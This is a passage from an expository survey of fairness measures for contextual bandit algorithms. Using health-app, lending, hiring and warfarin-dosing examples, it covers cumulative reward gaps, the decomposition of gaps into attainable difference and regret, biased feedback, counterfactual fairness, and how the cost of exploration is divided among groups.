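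Discounting makes the weights shrink gradually, by 0.1% per arrival in the table. Whether early or recent rounds get the most weight matters a great deal. A monitoring system would normally favor recent rounds. Reinforcement learning, which studies decisions that also change the situation for later decisions, usually discounts forward from the start, so early rewards weigh most. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses this convention and requires two groups' expected discounted rewards to differ by at most a tolerance ε.

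Chi and colleagues apply their requirement to fixed policies, as do Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) in *Fairness with Dynamics*. If response rates don't change, the value of a fixed policy for a group is the average reward its members can expect under it. The value gap therefore measures the difference in reward that the next arrivals can expect, but it leaves out the rewards people received while the algorithm was learning. Cumulative mean reward includes these, so it can depend on who arrives first. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, the gap in favour of men under LinUCB was 0.006 when the algorithm learned from all the women first and 0.039 when it learned from all the men first.

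No measure guarantees that equality is possible. Chi and colleagues construct a case in which each group is stuck in a different state and the reward depends only on the state, so no policy can change the gap. Equality would also be impossible in the health app if group B's success rates were 0.2 and 0.4, because group A's rate is at least 0.5 with either message. Wen and colleagues prove that equality is always possible when a person's benefit depends only on the action, such as whether a bank offers them a loan. The bank can then give everyone the same chance of an offer.

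The definition also depends on when checking starts. After four yes-or-no outcomes, an average can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so no algorithm could keep it between 0.6 and 0.7. Cano and colleagues therefore specify a burn-in time, before which the requirement doesn't apply. They consider this choice partly a value judgement, and give the example of a college that might wait two years before evaluating its admissions. In a bandit problem, much of the exploration happens during the burn-in. Rewards from this period still count towards the later average, but a large gap between groups during it doesn't violate the requirement.

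Their 2026 paper also defines one tolerable range for the difference between groups after the burn-in and a narrower one for its long-run limit. In one set of experiments, the difference may be up to 0.15 after the burn-in, but its limit should be within 0.075. The limit alone would be a poor test of how an algorithm treats people while it learns, because any phase of fixed length has less influence on the cumulative mean as more rewards are added.

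### Taking turns

When the app alternates which group it favors, the cumulative gap ends at zero even though each half has a gap of 0.2. If nobody uses the app in both halves, the members of group B who got the worse style get nothing in return, because the later benefit goes to other members of their group.

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about whole lives. In *Equality of when?*, Galanis and Veneziani (2017) compare people whose welfare over four periods of life is 10, 10, 0, 0 with others whose welfare is 0, 0, 10, 10. Everyone's lifetime total is 20, so a theory that looks only at complete lives finds no inequality. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected that such a theory allows any inequality, however severe, as long as people later change places. One alternative he described is to measure the inequality at each time and add up the results.

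The best defence of the cumulative average is that adding up the gaps in each period can't distinguish taking turns from constant disadvantage. Galanis and Veneziani show this with a second example, in which some people have 10 in every period and the others always have 0. Many natural ways of adding up inequality period by period rate this as exactly as unequal as the example in which people change places. The same happens with the app. If it can use only one style at a time, every schedule has a gap of 0.2 in each half, but the cumulative gap is 0 if the groups take turns being favoured and 0.2 if the app always favours group A. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that it is often impossible to satisfy everyone at once, so one should ask whether some group is systematically disregarded over a longer time.

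But this defence is much stronger if the same people keep coming back. A person who gets the worse style in spring and the better one in autumn has been compensated, whereas a patient in a clinical trial usually gets only one treatment. For people served once, a zero gap shows that the algorithm did not persistently favour either group, but not that anyone was compensated for a loss.

Comparing everyone with everyone across time would instead be too strict. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) discusses a requirement that women's average salary in 2022 be at least as high as men's in 2020, and vice versa. Average salaries could then never change. An algorithm that learned to serve both groups better would violate such a rule, because later arrivals would do better than earlier ones.

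A simpler remedy is to record the cumulative gap at several points. Alamdari and colleagues discuss scoring only the final state, averaging the scores over time, or taking the worst moment. Checked after each half, the app's gap is 0.2 and then 0, so the final score is 0, the average 0.1 and the worst 0.2. They also note that one might want unfairness in opposite directions to balance out, which requires recording which group was ahead at each check. The cumulative gap is slow to show a reversal. Group A stays ahead on this measure throughout the second half, even though group B is now getting the better messages.

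### A late repair

In the second history, the gap in current success rates drops from 0.3 to 0.1 as soon as the app starts sending group B the right message. The cumulative gap is still 0.28 after 1,000 more arrivals. It would fall to 0.20 after 9,000, and it would never fall below 0.10.

Cano and colleagues give the general reason in their 2025 paper. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the t-th outcome can change the average by at most 1/t. For a group average, t counts only that group's rounds. Group B has had about 1,800 reminders by the time of the repair, so the next one can change its average by less than 0.0006. Even if an algorithm corrects its policy at once, a group's cumulative average can therefore recover only gradually.

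Closing the cumulative gap quickly can do harm. The health app could bring the gap to zero by sending message 2 to everyone for the next 27,000 arrivals. Group B would do no better than under the repair, and group A would miss about 4,320 doses that it would have received with message 1, compared with the about 360 doses group B missed because of the original mistake.

Still, a measure that dropped to 0.10 immediately would leave out 1,800 reminders that went badly for group B. The repair doesn't help people who have already left, and it's reasonable for a record of past treatment to change slowly. A slow measure also makes it harder for a company to pass an audit by fixing its system the week before.

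However, because the cumulative mean changes slowly, it also hides new problems. If the app had treated the groups equally for 9,000 arrivals and then developed a gap of 0.3, the cumulative gap after another 1,000 would be only 0.03. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a more deliberate version, in which an algorithm acts fairly for a fixed number of decisions and with bias afterwards. An average over recent arrivals would show the change much sooner, so it makes sense to report both averages.

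### Equal groups with unequal subgroups

A group's average can look fine while some of its members do badly. Suppose that an app serves two groups of equal size, that half of each group is under 60, and that the success rates are these:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The reward gap between the groups is zero. The gap between younger and older people is also zero, since both average 0.6. Only a comparison of the four combinations of group and age shows that younger members of group B and older members of group A succeed half as often as the others.

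The US Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employment case. A state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones, and argued that this overall result was a defense to the discrimination claim. The Court disagreed, five to four. The relevant part of the law protects individual employees, so treating some Black candidates well didn't excuse an exam that had shut out others. The agency still had to show that the exam was related to the job.

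This ruling concerns candidates and depends on the wording of one statute, so it doesn't settle how to judge an app. But it shows why a good group average may not satisfy the group's members.

In defence of cumulative mean reward, the same formula works for smaller groups. Huang and colleagues note that their method extends to several sensitive attributes, and one could treat each combination of age and group as its own group. But it is hard to decide how finely to divide the groups, because each further division leaves fewer rounds per subgroup and makes its average less certain. Some differences that matter may also be missing from the data.

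### Clicks and pickups in place of benefit

Most systems can't observe benefit directly. Huang and colleagues say that rewards in recommendation come from purchases or customer feedback, and a health app may only record that someone tapped "taken" or picked up a prescription. Suppose 70% of group A and 60% of group B tap the button, but only 80% of those who tap in group A have taken the medicine, compared with 95% in group B. If nobody takes it without tapping, the true rates are 56% and 57%. The recorded rewards put group A ahead by 0.10, although group B is actually ahead by 0.01.

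The reward may also measure what the operator gains. Wen and colleagues therefore define separate rewards for the bank and the loan applicant. The bank maximises its risk-adjusted profit, while the fairness rule compares the applicants' reward, which is getting a loan, across groups. A company whose algorithm learns from clicks could likewise judge fairness by a different outcome.

Choosing that outcome is sometimes hard. In the lending simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, every loan counts equally towards a group's total, even though defaulting lowers a borrower's credit score. Chi and colleagues suggest applying their measure to predictive policing, with a reward based on the share of predicted crimes that officers discover. Equal rewards would then mean that the predictions are about equally accurate in different neighbourhoods, but not necessarily that residents benefit.

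Even the simulation that Huang and colleagues use to test their measure departs from the idea of benefit. In the example of Alice and Bob, the reward is an improvement in learning. In the simulation, it is

0.3 × video rating + 0.4 × student's education level + 0.3 × gender match,

where gender match is 1 if the student and the speaker have the same gender. Huang, Labille and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Bandit-based Recommendation*, justify the last term with findings that students learn more from teachers of their own gender. But the education term depends only on the student. The most educated student gets 0.4 more than the least educated one from the same video, even if neither learns anything. If education differs between the groups, part of the reward gap was there before the algorithm made any choice.

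The case for using such rewards anyway is that they are available quickly for everyone the algorithm serves, while better evidence, such as a blood test, may be slow and expensive. A proxy doesn't have to be accurate to give the right gap, as long as its average error is the same in both groups:

recorded gap = true gap + (average error for group A − average error for group B).

In the tapping example, the errors are 0.14 and 0.03, so a true gap of −0.01 becomes a recorded gap of 0.10. If both groups had overstated their doses by 0.14, the recorded gap would have been correct. The app's designers could estimate the difference between the errors by testing a random sample from each group.

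## Splitting a reward gap into group differences and the effects of learning

Even when a system records rewards accurately, two groups' average rewards can differ for two reasons. The available arms may work better for one group, or the algorithm may have made more bad choices for the other. Better learning removes only the second difference, and simple algebra separates the two.

### Deriving the split

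Suppose a person arrives with context x, which includes their group, and the algorithm picks arm a. Let μ(x, a) be the expected reward of that choice and μ*(x) the expected reward of the best arm for that person. Then

μ(x, a) = μ*(x) − [μ*(x) − μ(x, a)].

The bracket is the regret in that round. Now add up both sides over all rounds that served group g and divide by the number of those rounds, n(g). The left side becomes the group's expected cumulative mean reward. On the right, the first term becomes the group's attainable reward V(g), and the second becomes its group regret R(g) divided by n(g). Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

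expected reward gap = [V(A) − V(B)] − [R(A)/n(A) − R(B)/n(B)].

Huang and colleagues define both the cumulative mean reward and regret against the best arm, and this identity connects the two. It holds for any algorithm and doesn't require rewards to be linear in the features, but it takes the list of arrivals as given. If poorly served people stop using the system, the algorithm also affects V(g), because it changes which people are in the average.

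As an algorithm learns to serve both groups well, its regret per round approaches zero and its reward gap approaches the difference in attainable reward. If that difference is 0.10 in favour of group A, the gap can be zero only when group A's regret per round is 0.10 higher than group B's. Once group B always gets its best arm, the algorithm can close the gap only by giving group A arms that are worse than its best.

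### The health app after 1,000 and 10,000 reminders

In the health app, the attainable rewards are 0.7 for group A (message 1) and 0.6 for group B (message 2). A wrong message lowers the success rate by 0.2 in either group. Suppose a group-aware app has sent 40 wrong messages to each group after 1,000 arrivals, and 60 to each group after 10,000.

| | After 1,000 arrivals | After 10,000 arrivals |
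|---|---|---|
| Doses lost in each group | 8 | 12 |
| Mean reward, group A | 0.69 | 0.6985 |
| Mean reward, group B | 0.56 | 0.594 |
| Reward gap | 0.13 | 0.1045 |
| Part due to attainable reward | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Part due to learning | 0.03 | 0.0045 |

In the first 1,000 arrivals, each group loses eight doses, but group B receives 200 reminders and group A receives 800. The loss per reminder is therefore 0.04 doses for group B and 0.01 for group A. Equal group regret can leave a reward gap whenever the groups differ in size.

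The table gives expected values. In a single run of 1,000 arrivals, chance would typically move the gap by about 0.04, which is more than the part of the gap due to learning.

The same arithmetic explains the two histories from the previous section. In the late repair, group B received the wrong message 1,800 times out of 2,000, so 0.10 of the 0.28 gap comes from the difference in attainable reward and 0.18 from bad choices. In the app that took turns, each group could have averaged 0.7 per reminder but averaged 0.6. The gap was zero because both groups lost the same 0.1, and a measure that only compares the groups can't detect a loss they share.

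"Learning" is a loose label for the second part, which counts every choice of a worse arm, whatever the reason. The algorithm may have been exploring, it may have kept relying on a wrong estimate, or its designers may have set it to favour one group.

### Different people or different results for similar people

The attainable part can itself have two sources. Suppose a learning app's best video gives an average reward of 0.8 to students at a higher level of education and 0.5 to students at a lower level, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 70% of students are at the higher level, compared with 40% in group B. The attainable rewards are

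group A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71,
group B: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

The gap of 0.09 comes entirely from the mix of contexts. Students at the same level do equally well in both groups.

In general, let p(x) be the share of a group's members who have context x, not counting the group itself, and m(x) the reward they would get from their best arm. With bars for the average of the two groups' values, the attainable difference is

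Σ [p_A(x) − p_B(x)] × m̄(x) + Σ p̄(x) × [m_A(x) − m_B(x)].

The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the difference within contexts. Economists split wage gaps in much the same way, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

The two parts can have opposite signs. If group B's rewards were 0.85 and 0.55, its students would do better than group A's at both levels, but its average would be 0.67, still 0.04 below group A's.

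When the groups differ both in mix and in rewards within levels, the split also depends on a convention about whose rewards are used to value the difference in mix. Suppose group B's reward at the higher level is 0.7 instead of 0.8, so that its average is 0.58 and the gap is 0.13. Using group A's rewards, the mix accounts for 0.09 of the gap and differences within levels for 0.04. Using group B's rewards, the mix accounts for 0.06 and differences within levels for 0.07. Averaging the two splits gives 0.075 and 0.055, which treats the groups alike but is no more correct than either split.

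Chi and colleagues prove a related result for problems in which decisions change people's later situations. The gap between the groups' discounted rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two distances, where γ is the discount factor. The first distance is the largest difference between the groups' rewards for the same state and action. The second measures how differently the groups are spread over states and actions, and it is the only one a policy can change. Because the result gives only an upper limit, it can't be used to calculate how much of an actual gap comes from each source.

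Whether a difference in mix is unfair depends on where it came from and what the system is for. The learning app already benefits similar students equally, as Huang and colleagues wanted. But if schools had kept members of group B out of higher education, a measure that accepted the mix would ignore the effect of that exclusion. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that makes this judgement explicit by requiring the analyst to state which differences count as acceptable.

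### Whether the attainable difference is intrinsic

It is tempting to call the attainable difference intrinsic, because further learning won't remove it. The word suggests a fixed property of the groups, but the designers of the health app could change the difference without changing a single patient:

| Set-up | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
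| Message 2 withdrawn | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| New message that works for 70% of group B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| App also knows who in group B works nights | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.10 |

The second and third rows change which arms the app offers. Attainable reward is the best result from the messages written so far, so if the writers mostly had group A in mind, part of the difference in attainable reward between the groups comes from what they wrote.

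The last row changes what the app knows. Suppose half of group B works nights. Message 1 succeeds with 10% of the night workers and 70% of the day workers, and message 2 with 90% and 30%. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.6, as in the original table. If the app can't tell night workers from day workers, it does best by sending everyone in group B message 2. If it can, it reaches 0.9 by sending night workers message 2 and 0.7 by sending day workers message 1. More information can never lower a group's attainable reward, but it may help one group more than the other, so the difference between the groups can rise or fall.

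The same problem occurs in real data. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* studies records of reminders to pick up prescriptions. Female patients had higher pickup rates than male patients, which the paper attributes to unobserved differences in behaviour or context. A policy that maximised the total pickup rate widened the gap. Without knowing what those differences are, nobody can tell whether sending another message or asking the patient one more question would have narrowed the gap.

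The split also depends on whether the benchmark policy may use a person's group. If the app may not use it, the policy with the highest total reward sends everyone message 1, and the gap is 0.30. Measured against the best group-aware policy, 0.10 of this gap is attainable difference and 0.20 is regret, but measured against the best group-blind policy, the whole 0.30 is attainable difference and there is no regret. The patients' results are identical in both cases, so anyone who reports such a split needs to state which benchmark they used.

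Finally, the attainable difference depends on how the system records rewards. An app that learned perfectly from the misleading button taps in the previous section would still show group A's false lead of 0.10.

### Correcting for biased rewards

Some researchers have included the recording error in the bandit problem and had the algorithm estimate it. They mostly study groups of candidates, but the question of what can be inferred from the data is the same for groups of recipients.

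Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, use the example of a lender who sees a down payment soon after granting a loan and the final repayment only much later. The down payment may understate how good one group's loans are. For a candidate i with features x, they assume

recorded reward = βᵢ·x + ψ·x + noise,

where βᵢ·x is the true expected reward and ψ, the societal-bias term, is zero for the unaffected group.

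The records show only the sum βᵢ + ψ for the affected group, because adding any amount to every βᵢ in that group and subtracting it from ψ would leave the data unchanged. To separate βᵢ from ψ, Schumann and colleagues assume that the two groups' true average rewards are equal. With more than two groups, the user has to supply the common average.

If the average recorded reward is 0.60 for loans to women and 0.50 for loans to men, this assumption implies a bias of 0.10 against men, so the algorithm raises its estimates for men by 0.10. If the true averages were 0.60 and 0.55, the correction would be twice as large as it should be. The mistake could not be detected from more down payments, although it might eventually be detected from final repayments.

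The algorithm fits one regression for each group and compares the regressions' predictions at the same features, so the bias it measures depends on which features it has. If the students in the education example were loan applicants, an algorithm that used their education as a feature would measure no bias, while one that didn't would count the whole difference of 0.09 as bias.

One of the paper's two real datasets shows why the assumption matters. In records of family income in the Philippines, households headed by women often earned more than those headed by men, so Schumann and colleagues treated male-headed households as the disadvantaged group. Their algorithm eventually selected these households about half of the time. But the paper attributes the income difference to the many Filipino women who work abroad, which suggests that the incomes really did differ. If so, the correction reflects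 a decision that this difference should not count, and calling the difference measurement bias is misleading. The other dataset contains risk scores for defendants, where there is more reason to suspect the scores themselves. Schumann and colleagues could not calculate the regret on unbiased rewards for either dataset, because nobody had observed those rewards.

The assumption would be much more dangerous if applied to recipients. In the late repair, it would mean attributing the entire gap of 0.28 to faulty records, including the 0.18 that group B lost because the app sent the wrong message.

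Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, replace equal averages with a different assumption. In their model, one set of weights γ determines the true value of every candidate, and the evaluation adds a fixed amount ω for one group and subtracts it for the other:

evaluation = x·γ ± ω + noise.

Two candidates with the same features have the same true value under this model, so any systematic difference between their evaluations must be bias. Exact matches aren't necessary, as long as features and groups vary enough to separate γ from ω. The groups may have different averages. But if one group is stronger in some way that the features don't capture, that strength will wrongly show up as favourable bias.

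The bias doesn't change the ranking within a group, so it matters only when the employer compares the best candidates of both groups. Those few candidates may not differ in the ways needed to reveal ω, in which case the employer has to select people it already knows to be weaker, just to measure the bias. In the hardest cases, this raises regret from order √T to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. At a million rounds, that is ten times as much regret, ignoring constants.

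The algorithm's own choices may also change the bias. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a hiring committee that prefers people similar to its members, and everyone it hires then joins the committee. Each arm is a group of applicants. In the simplest version, a group's average evaluation is its true value times its share of the committee.

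Suppose the weaker group's true value is 0.4 and the stronger group's is 0.6, and the committee starts with 100 members from the weaker group and 10 from the stronger one. The average evaluations are then about 0.36 for the weaker group and 0.05 for the stronger one. An algorithm that relies on these evaluations hires from the weaker group, which increases that group's share and raises its evaluations further. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can incur linear regret in this way. They solve the problem by hiring from all remaining groups in turn, so that the groups' shares become similar, and dropping a group only when the evidence against it is strong. In the example, the stronger group's average evaluation overtakes the weaker group's after 170 hires from each.

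This works without knowing the exact form of the bias, but it assumes that groups with equal shares face equal bias. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the true values never appear in the data.

### Imagining the same person in the other group

Comparing people within a context leads to a causal question: would this person have received a different reward if they had belonged to the other group? In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a fairness measure for predictions based on this question, called counterfactual fairness. Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, apply it to the rewards of people who receive recommendations. For a person with features x and a policy π, they define

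Δ(x) = E[reward under π if the group were A | x] − E[reward under π if the group were B | x],

and the policy is fair to that person if Δ(x) lies between −τ and τ.

Keeping the arm choice the same on both sides of the comparison has odd consequences for the health app. If group membership itself makes a message work better or worse, message 1 has an effect of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and message 2 has an effect of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the app may send only message 2. Group A's success rate drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and group B's stays at 0.6. With zero tolerance, the app has to randomize, sending message 1 a quarter of the time. Both groups then succeed at a rate of 0.55, which is worse than each would do with the message that suits it. *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (2021), which uses a similar criterion, acknowledges that the arm with the highest reward may be unfair.

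In the education example, the result depends on whether group membership influences education. If it doesn't, Δ is zero for every student, even though the groups' averages differ by 0.09. If it does, a student from group B at the lower level might have reached the higher level as a member of group A. Their reward as a member of group A could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, so the effect is between 0 and 0.3. Huang, Zhang and Wu derive such bounds for cases where the data and the causal diagram don't determine the effect. They also assume that no hidden factor influences two of the observed variables, which would rule out unrecorded night shifts linked to both group and response.

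Their algorithm, F-UCB, chooses only among policies whose estimated effect, plus a margin of error, is within the tolerance. They compared it with Fair-LinUCB, which Huang and colleagues designed to equalise group averages, over 5,000 simulated video recommendations. At a tolerance of 0.1, Fair-LinUCB broke the individual limit 2,053 times and F-UCB never did, but F-UCB had a higher total regret, 361 against about 250. So an algorithm built to equalise group averages can still treat many individuals unequally by the counterfactual standard. F-UCB's record of zero violations relies on a reward formula that the researchers wrote themselves and a causal diagram estimated from the same dataset.

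Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, question whether such a guarantee is possible in the first rounds, because an algorithm without data can't certify any policy as fair unless someone gives it a safe one. They instead allow early violations and limit their total. In a later paper, *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, they set separate limits for direct, indirect and spurious effects. In the education example, if a video worked less well for group B at the same education level, the loss would be a direct effect. A loss would be indirect if it arose because group membership affected someone's education, and spurious if it arose because group membership and education both depend on where people grew up.

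Causal methods can also split the gap itself. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, separate the direct effect of group on reward, with the person's state and the decision held fixed, from effects that pass through the state or the decision. For a health app that has finished learning, the answer depends on whose message one holds fixed:

| Message held fixed | Direct effect | Effect through the decision | Gap |
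|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's (message 2) | −0.10 | +0.20 | 0.10 |
| Group A's (message 1) | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The direct effect favours group B in the first row and group A in the second. Splitting the same app's reward gap into attainable reward and regret gives an attainable difference of 0.10 and no regret. The results differ because Deng and colleagues count choosing a suitable message as an effect of the decision, whereas the regret split includes only the failure to choose one.

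Their approach is more useful when decisions have lasting consequences, because it also covers inequality carried over from the past. They argue that if the environment treats the groups differently, equal results require different decisions for each group. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, also separate a policy's immediate effect from its delayed effect. They attribute to the environment any difference that would arise under a reference policy, so the split depends on the choice of that policy as much as regret depends on the choice of benchmark. For yes-or-no decisions, *Mind the Gap* (2024) splits differences into those inherited from real outcomes and those that arise when a system turns a score into a decision.

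All of these methods rely on a comparison that nobody can observe directly. Suppose every member of group A had the higher education level and a reward of 0.8, and every member of group B had the lower level and a reward of 0.5. The records would be the same whether education or group membership caused the whole difference, but the counterfactual effect would be 0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

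Huh, Bae and Lee (2026) prove in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* that no algorithm can always resolve this ambiguity. They construct two cases that produce identical data under every policy but have different best fair arms. For any algorithm, the expected sum of regret and fairness violations over T rounds is at least T/8 in at least one of the cases.

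The problem becomes solvable if the observed features, pooled over all arms, vary in every direction that the reward model uses. The learning app would need some students whose education isn't typical of their group. Even then, the algorithm may have to choose a low-reward arm because that is the only way to learn whether the most rewarding arm is fair. Huh and colleagues show that the combined loss is of order T^(2/3) in the hardest cases and give an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

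## Group regret: who pays for exploration

Group regret is the total reward a group has lost because the algorithm didn't always choose the best arm for its members. Unlike the causal measures, it doesn't require imagining the same person in another group.

The reward gap measures how much more one group received than the other, and group regret measures how far each group fell short of its own best. If the health app always sends the right message, the gap is still 0.10, but neither group has any regret. If the app instead tosses a coin to choose group A's messages, both groups average 0.6 and the gap is zero, but group A loses 0.1 doses per reminder. Checking whether an algorithm used one group to learn for the other therefore requires looking at each group's regret.

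### One group tests, the other benefits

When two groups share an arm, an algorithm can learn about it from either group, so it can shift the regret of exploring that arm from one group to the other. Baek and Farias (2021) show this with two groups and three arms in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*.

In a medical version of their example, two hospitals treat equally many patients and share their results. East can prescribe drugs 1 and 2, and West can prescribe drugs 1 and 3. The average benefits of drugs 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Drug 1 is the worse choice at both hospitals, but they can learn this only by giving it to some patients. For simplicity, assume the average benefits of drugs 2 and 3 are already known.

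An algorithm that learns reliably must try a worse drug about (2/Δ²) × ln T times in the long run, where Δ is the difference between that drug and the hospital's best one. Smaller differences take more tests to detect. On its own, East would need 8 ln T tests of drug 1 at a loss of 0.5 each, for a regret of 4 ln T. West would need only 4.1 ln T tests at a loss of 0.7 each, for a regret of about 2.9 ln T.

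If the hospitals share their results, 8 ln T tests are enough for both. Each test adds 0.5 to regret at East and 0.7 at West, so total regret is lowest when East's patients take all the tests. East's patients then have exactly as much regret as they would if West didn't exist, while West's patients have almost none.

Baek and Farias prove that if each group has a fixed set of arms and one group's best arm is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible total regret in the long run leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone. This happens because its members lose the least by trying a bad arm and need the most evidence that the arm is bad.

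An algorithm can do this without being designed to. In the example, KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB1, gives a patient drug 1 when the plausible upper limit on that drug's benefit exceeds the benefit of the hospital's other drug. The limit rises slowly while nobody takes drug 1. When it passes 0.5, the benefit of East's other drug, an East patient gets drug 1, and the new result usually lowers the limit before it can reach 0.7, the benefit of West's other drug. When Baek and Farias simulated 3,000 patients, West's regret hardly grew after the first 200.

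*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) proves a similar result for separate decision-makers. Someone who watches another person learn with a UCB rule can keep their own total regret below a fixed limit, however many choices they make.

Sharing doesn't always create a conflict. If drug 1 were East's best drug, East's patients would take it anyway, and West would learn about it without anyone giving up a better drug.

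### Dividing the cost by bargaining

Baek and Farias treat the division of these losses as a bargaining problem. They first calculate the regret each group would have if it learned alone, called the disagreement point. A group's gain from sharing is how far its regret falls below that level. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the groups' gains. The policy with the lowest total regret leaves at least one group with no gain, so its product is zero, the worst possible score.

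For the hospitals, the solution assigns about a quarter of the tests to West. The table gives regret in multiples of ln T.

| | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

Nash derived his solution from four conditions. No other outcome may make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. The outcome must stay the same if the units of one party's gains change, or if options that nobody would have chosen are removed.

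The condition about units conveniently removes the need to compare benefits between groups, but it also means that the solution doesn't depend on how much is at stake for each group. If every loss at East were ten times as serious, East would still do three quarters of the tests.

Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB, has to find this division without knowing how good the arms are. In each round, it uses its current estimates to calculate what share of each inferior arm's tests each group should take. It also finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound for each group. An arriving person gets one of these arms if it is available to them and their group has taken no more than its share of that arm's tests so far. Otherwise they get the arm with the highest estimated reward. In the long run, the product of the gains reaches the highest value any reliable learning algorithm can achieve.

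The price of fairness is the part of the total gain from sharing that the groups give up by using the bargaining solution. Sharing could save the two hospitals 2.86 ln T in total, and under the bargaining solution it saves 2.45 ln T, so the price is 14%. For G groups, Baek and Farias prove that

price of fairness ≤ 1 − r × (2√G − 1)/G.

Each group's maximum gain is the most it could gain without making any other group worse off than it would be alone, and r is the smallest of these maximum gains divided by the largest. For the hospitals, r is 0.71 and the limit is 35%. The limit approaches 100% as the number of groups grows, but it can't exceed 50% if every arm is available either to all groups or to only one.

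The typical price of fairness may be much lower. When Baek and Farias gave each group a random selection of ten arms, the median price was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In a structure they designed to be difficult, it rose from 33% to 52%. In the simulation with 3,000 patients, the price was 6.5%, and total regret was 4.7% higher than under KL-UCB.

Nash regret is a different measure from group regret, despite the similar name. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that it uses the geometric mean of expected rewards instead of the ordinary mean. Expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so treating anyone very badly lowers the score. Nash regret doesn't compare what a group gets with what the group could have achieved alone.

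### Warfarin doses for patients of different races and ages

Baek and Farias also applied the bargaining solution to warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause serious harm. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The three arms were a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium dose (3 to 7 mg) and a high dose (over 7 mg). The reward was 1 if the chosen range included the patient's right dose and 0 if not.

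They fitted a linear model for each arm, using features such as age, weight and two genes that affect the response to warfarin. They then assumed these models were correct and calculated each group's long-run regret, again in multiples of ln T.

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
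| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, sharing data reduces race B's regret by 69.2 but race C's by only 7.6. Bargaining more than triples race C's gain, to 24.6, and lowers race B's to 49.4, while the total gain falls by only 0.8%. Bargaining has a smaller effect on the age groups, raising the younger patients' gain from 13.1 to 15.4, but it reduces the total gain by more, about 6%.

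Baek and Farias attribute this difference to the algorithm's features, which included age but not race. Patients of different races could therefore have the same recorded features, and a result for one applied directly to the others. Patients in the two age groups never had the same features, so the algorithm could use results from one group to learn about the other only through the model's shared weights.

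The bargaining solution leaves regret far from equal. Race C still bears about two thirds of the total because it would have had even more regret learning alone. Whether this is fair depends on whether learning alone is a reasonable disagreement point. A group whose doses are hard to learn starts at a disadvantage through no fault of its own, and the solution preserves much of that disadvantage.

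The figures are also for a very long run. For 5,700 patients, the formula would give about 680 missed correct doses under the policy with the lowest total regret and about 687 under bargaining, but it may be inaccurate for so few patients.

### When a large group makes a small one worse off

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) show in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that a group can be worse off when an algorithm also learns from another group, even if both groups respond to every arm in the same way.

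In one example, an app gives directions to drivers who have to cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the other 5% can reach both. The app can choose between the bridges for only 0.25% of all users.

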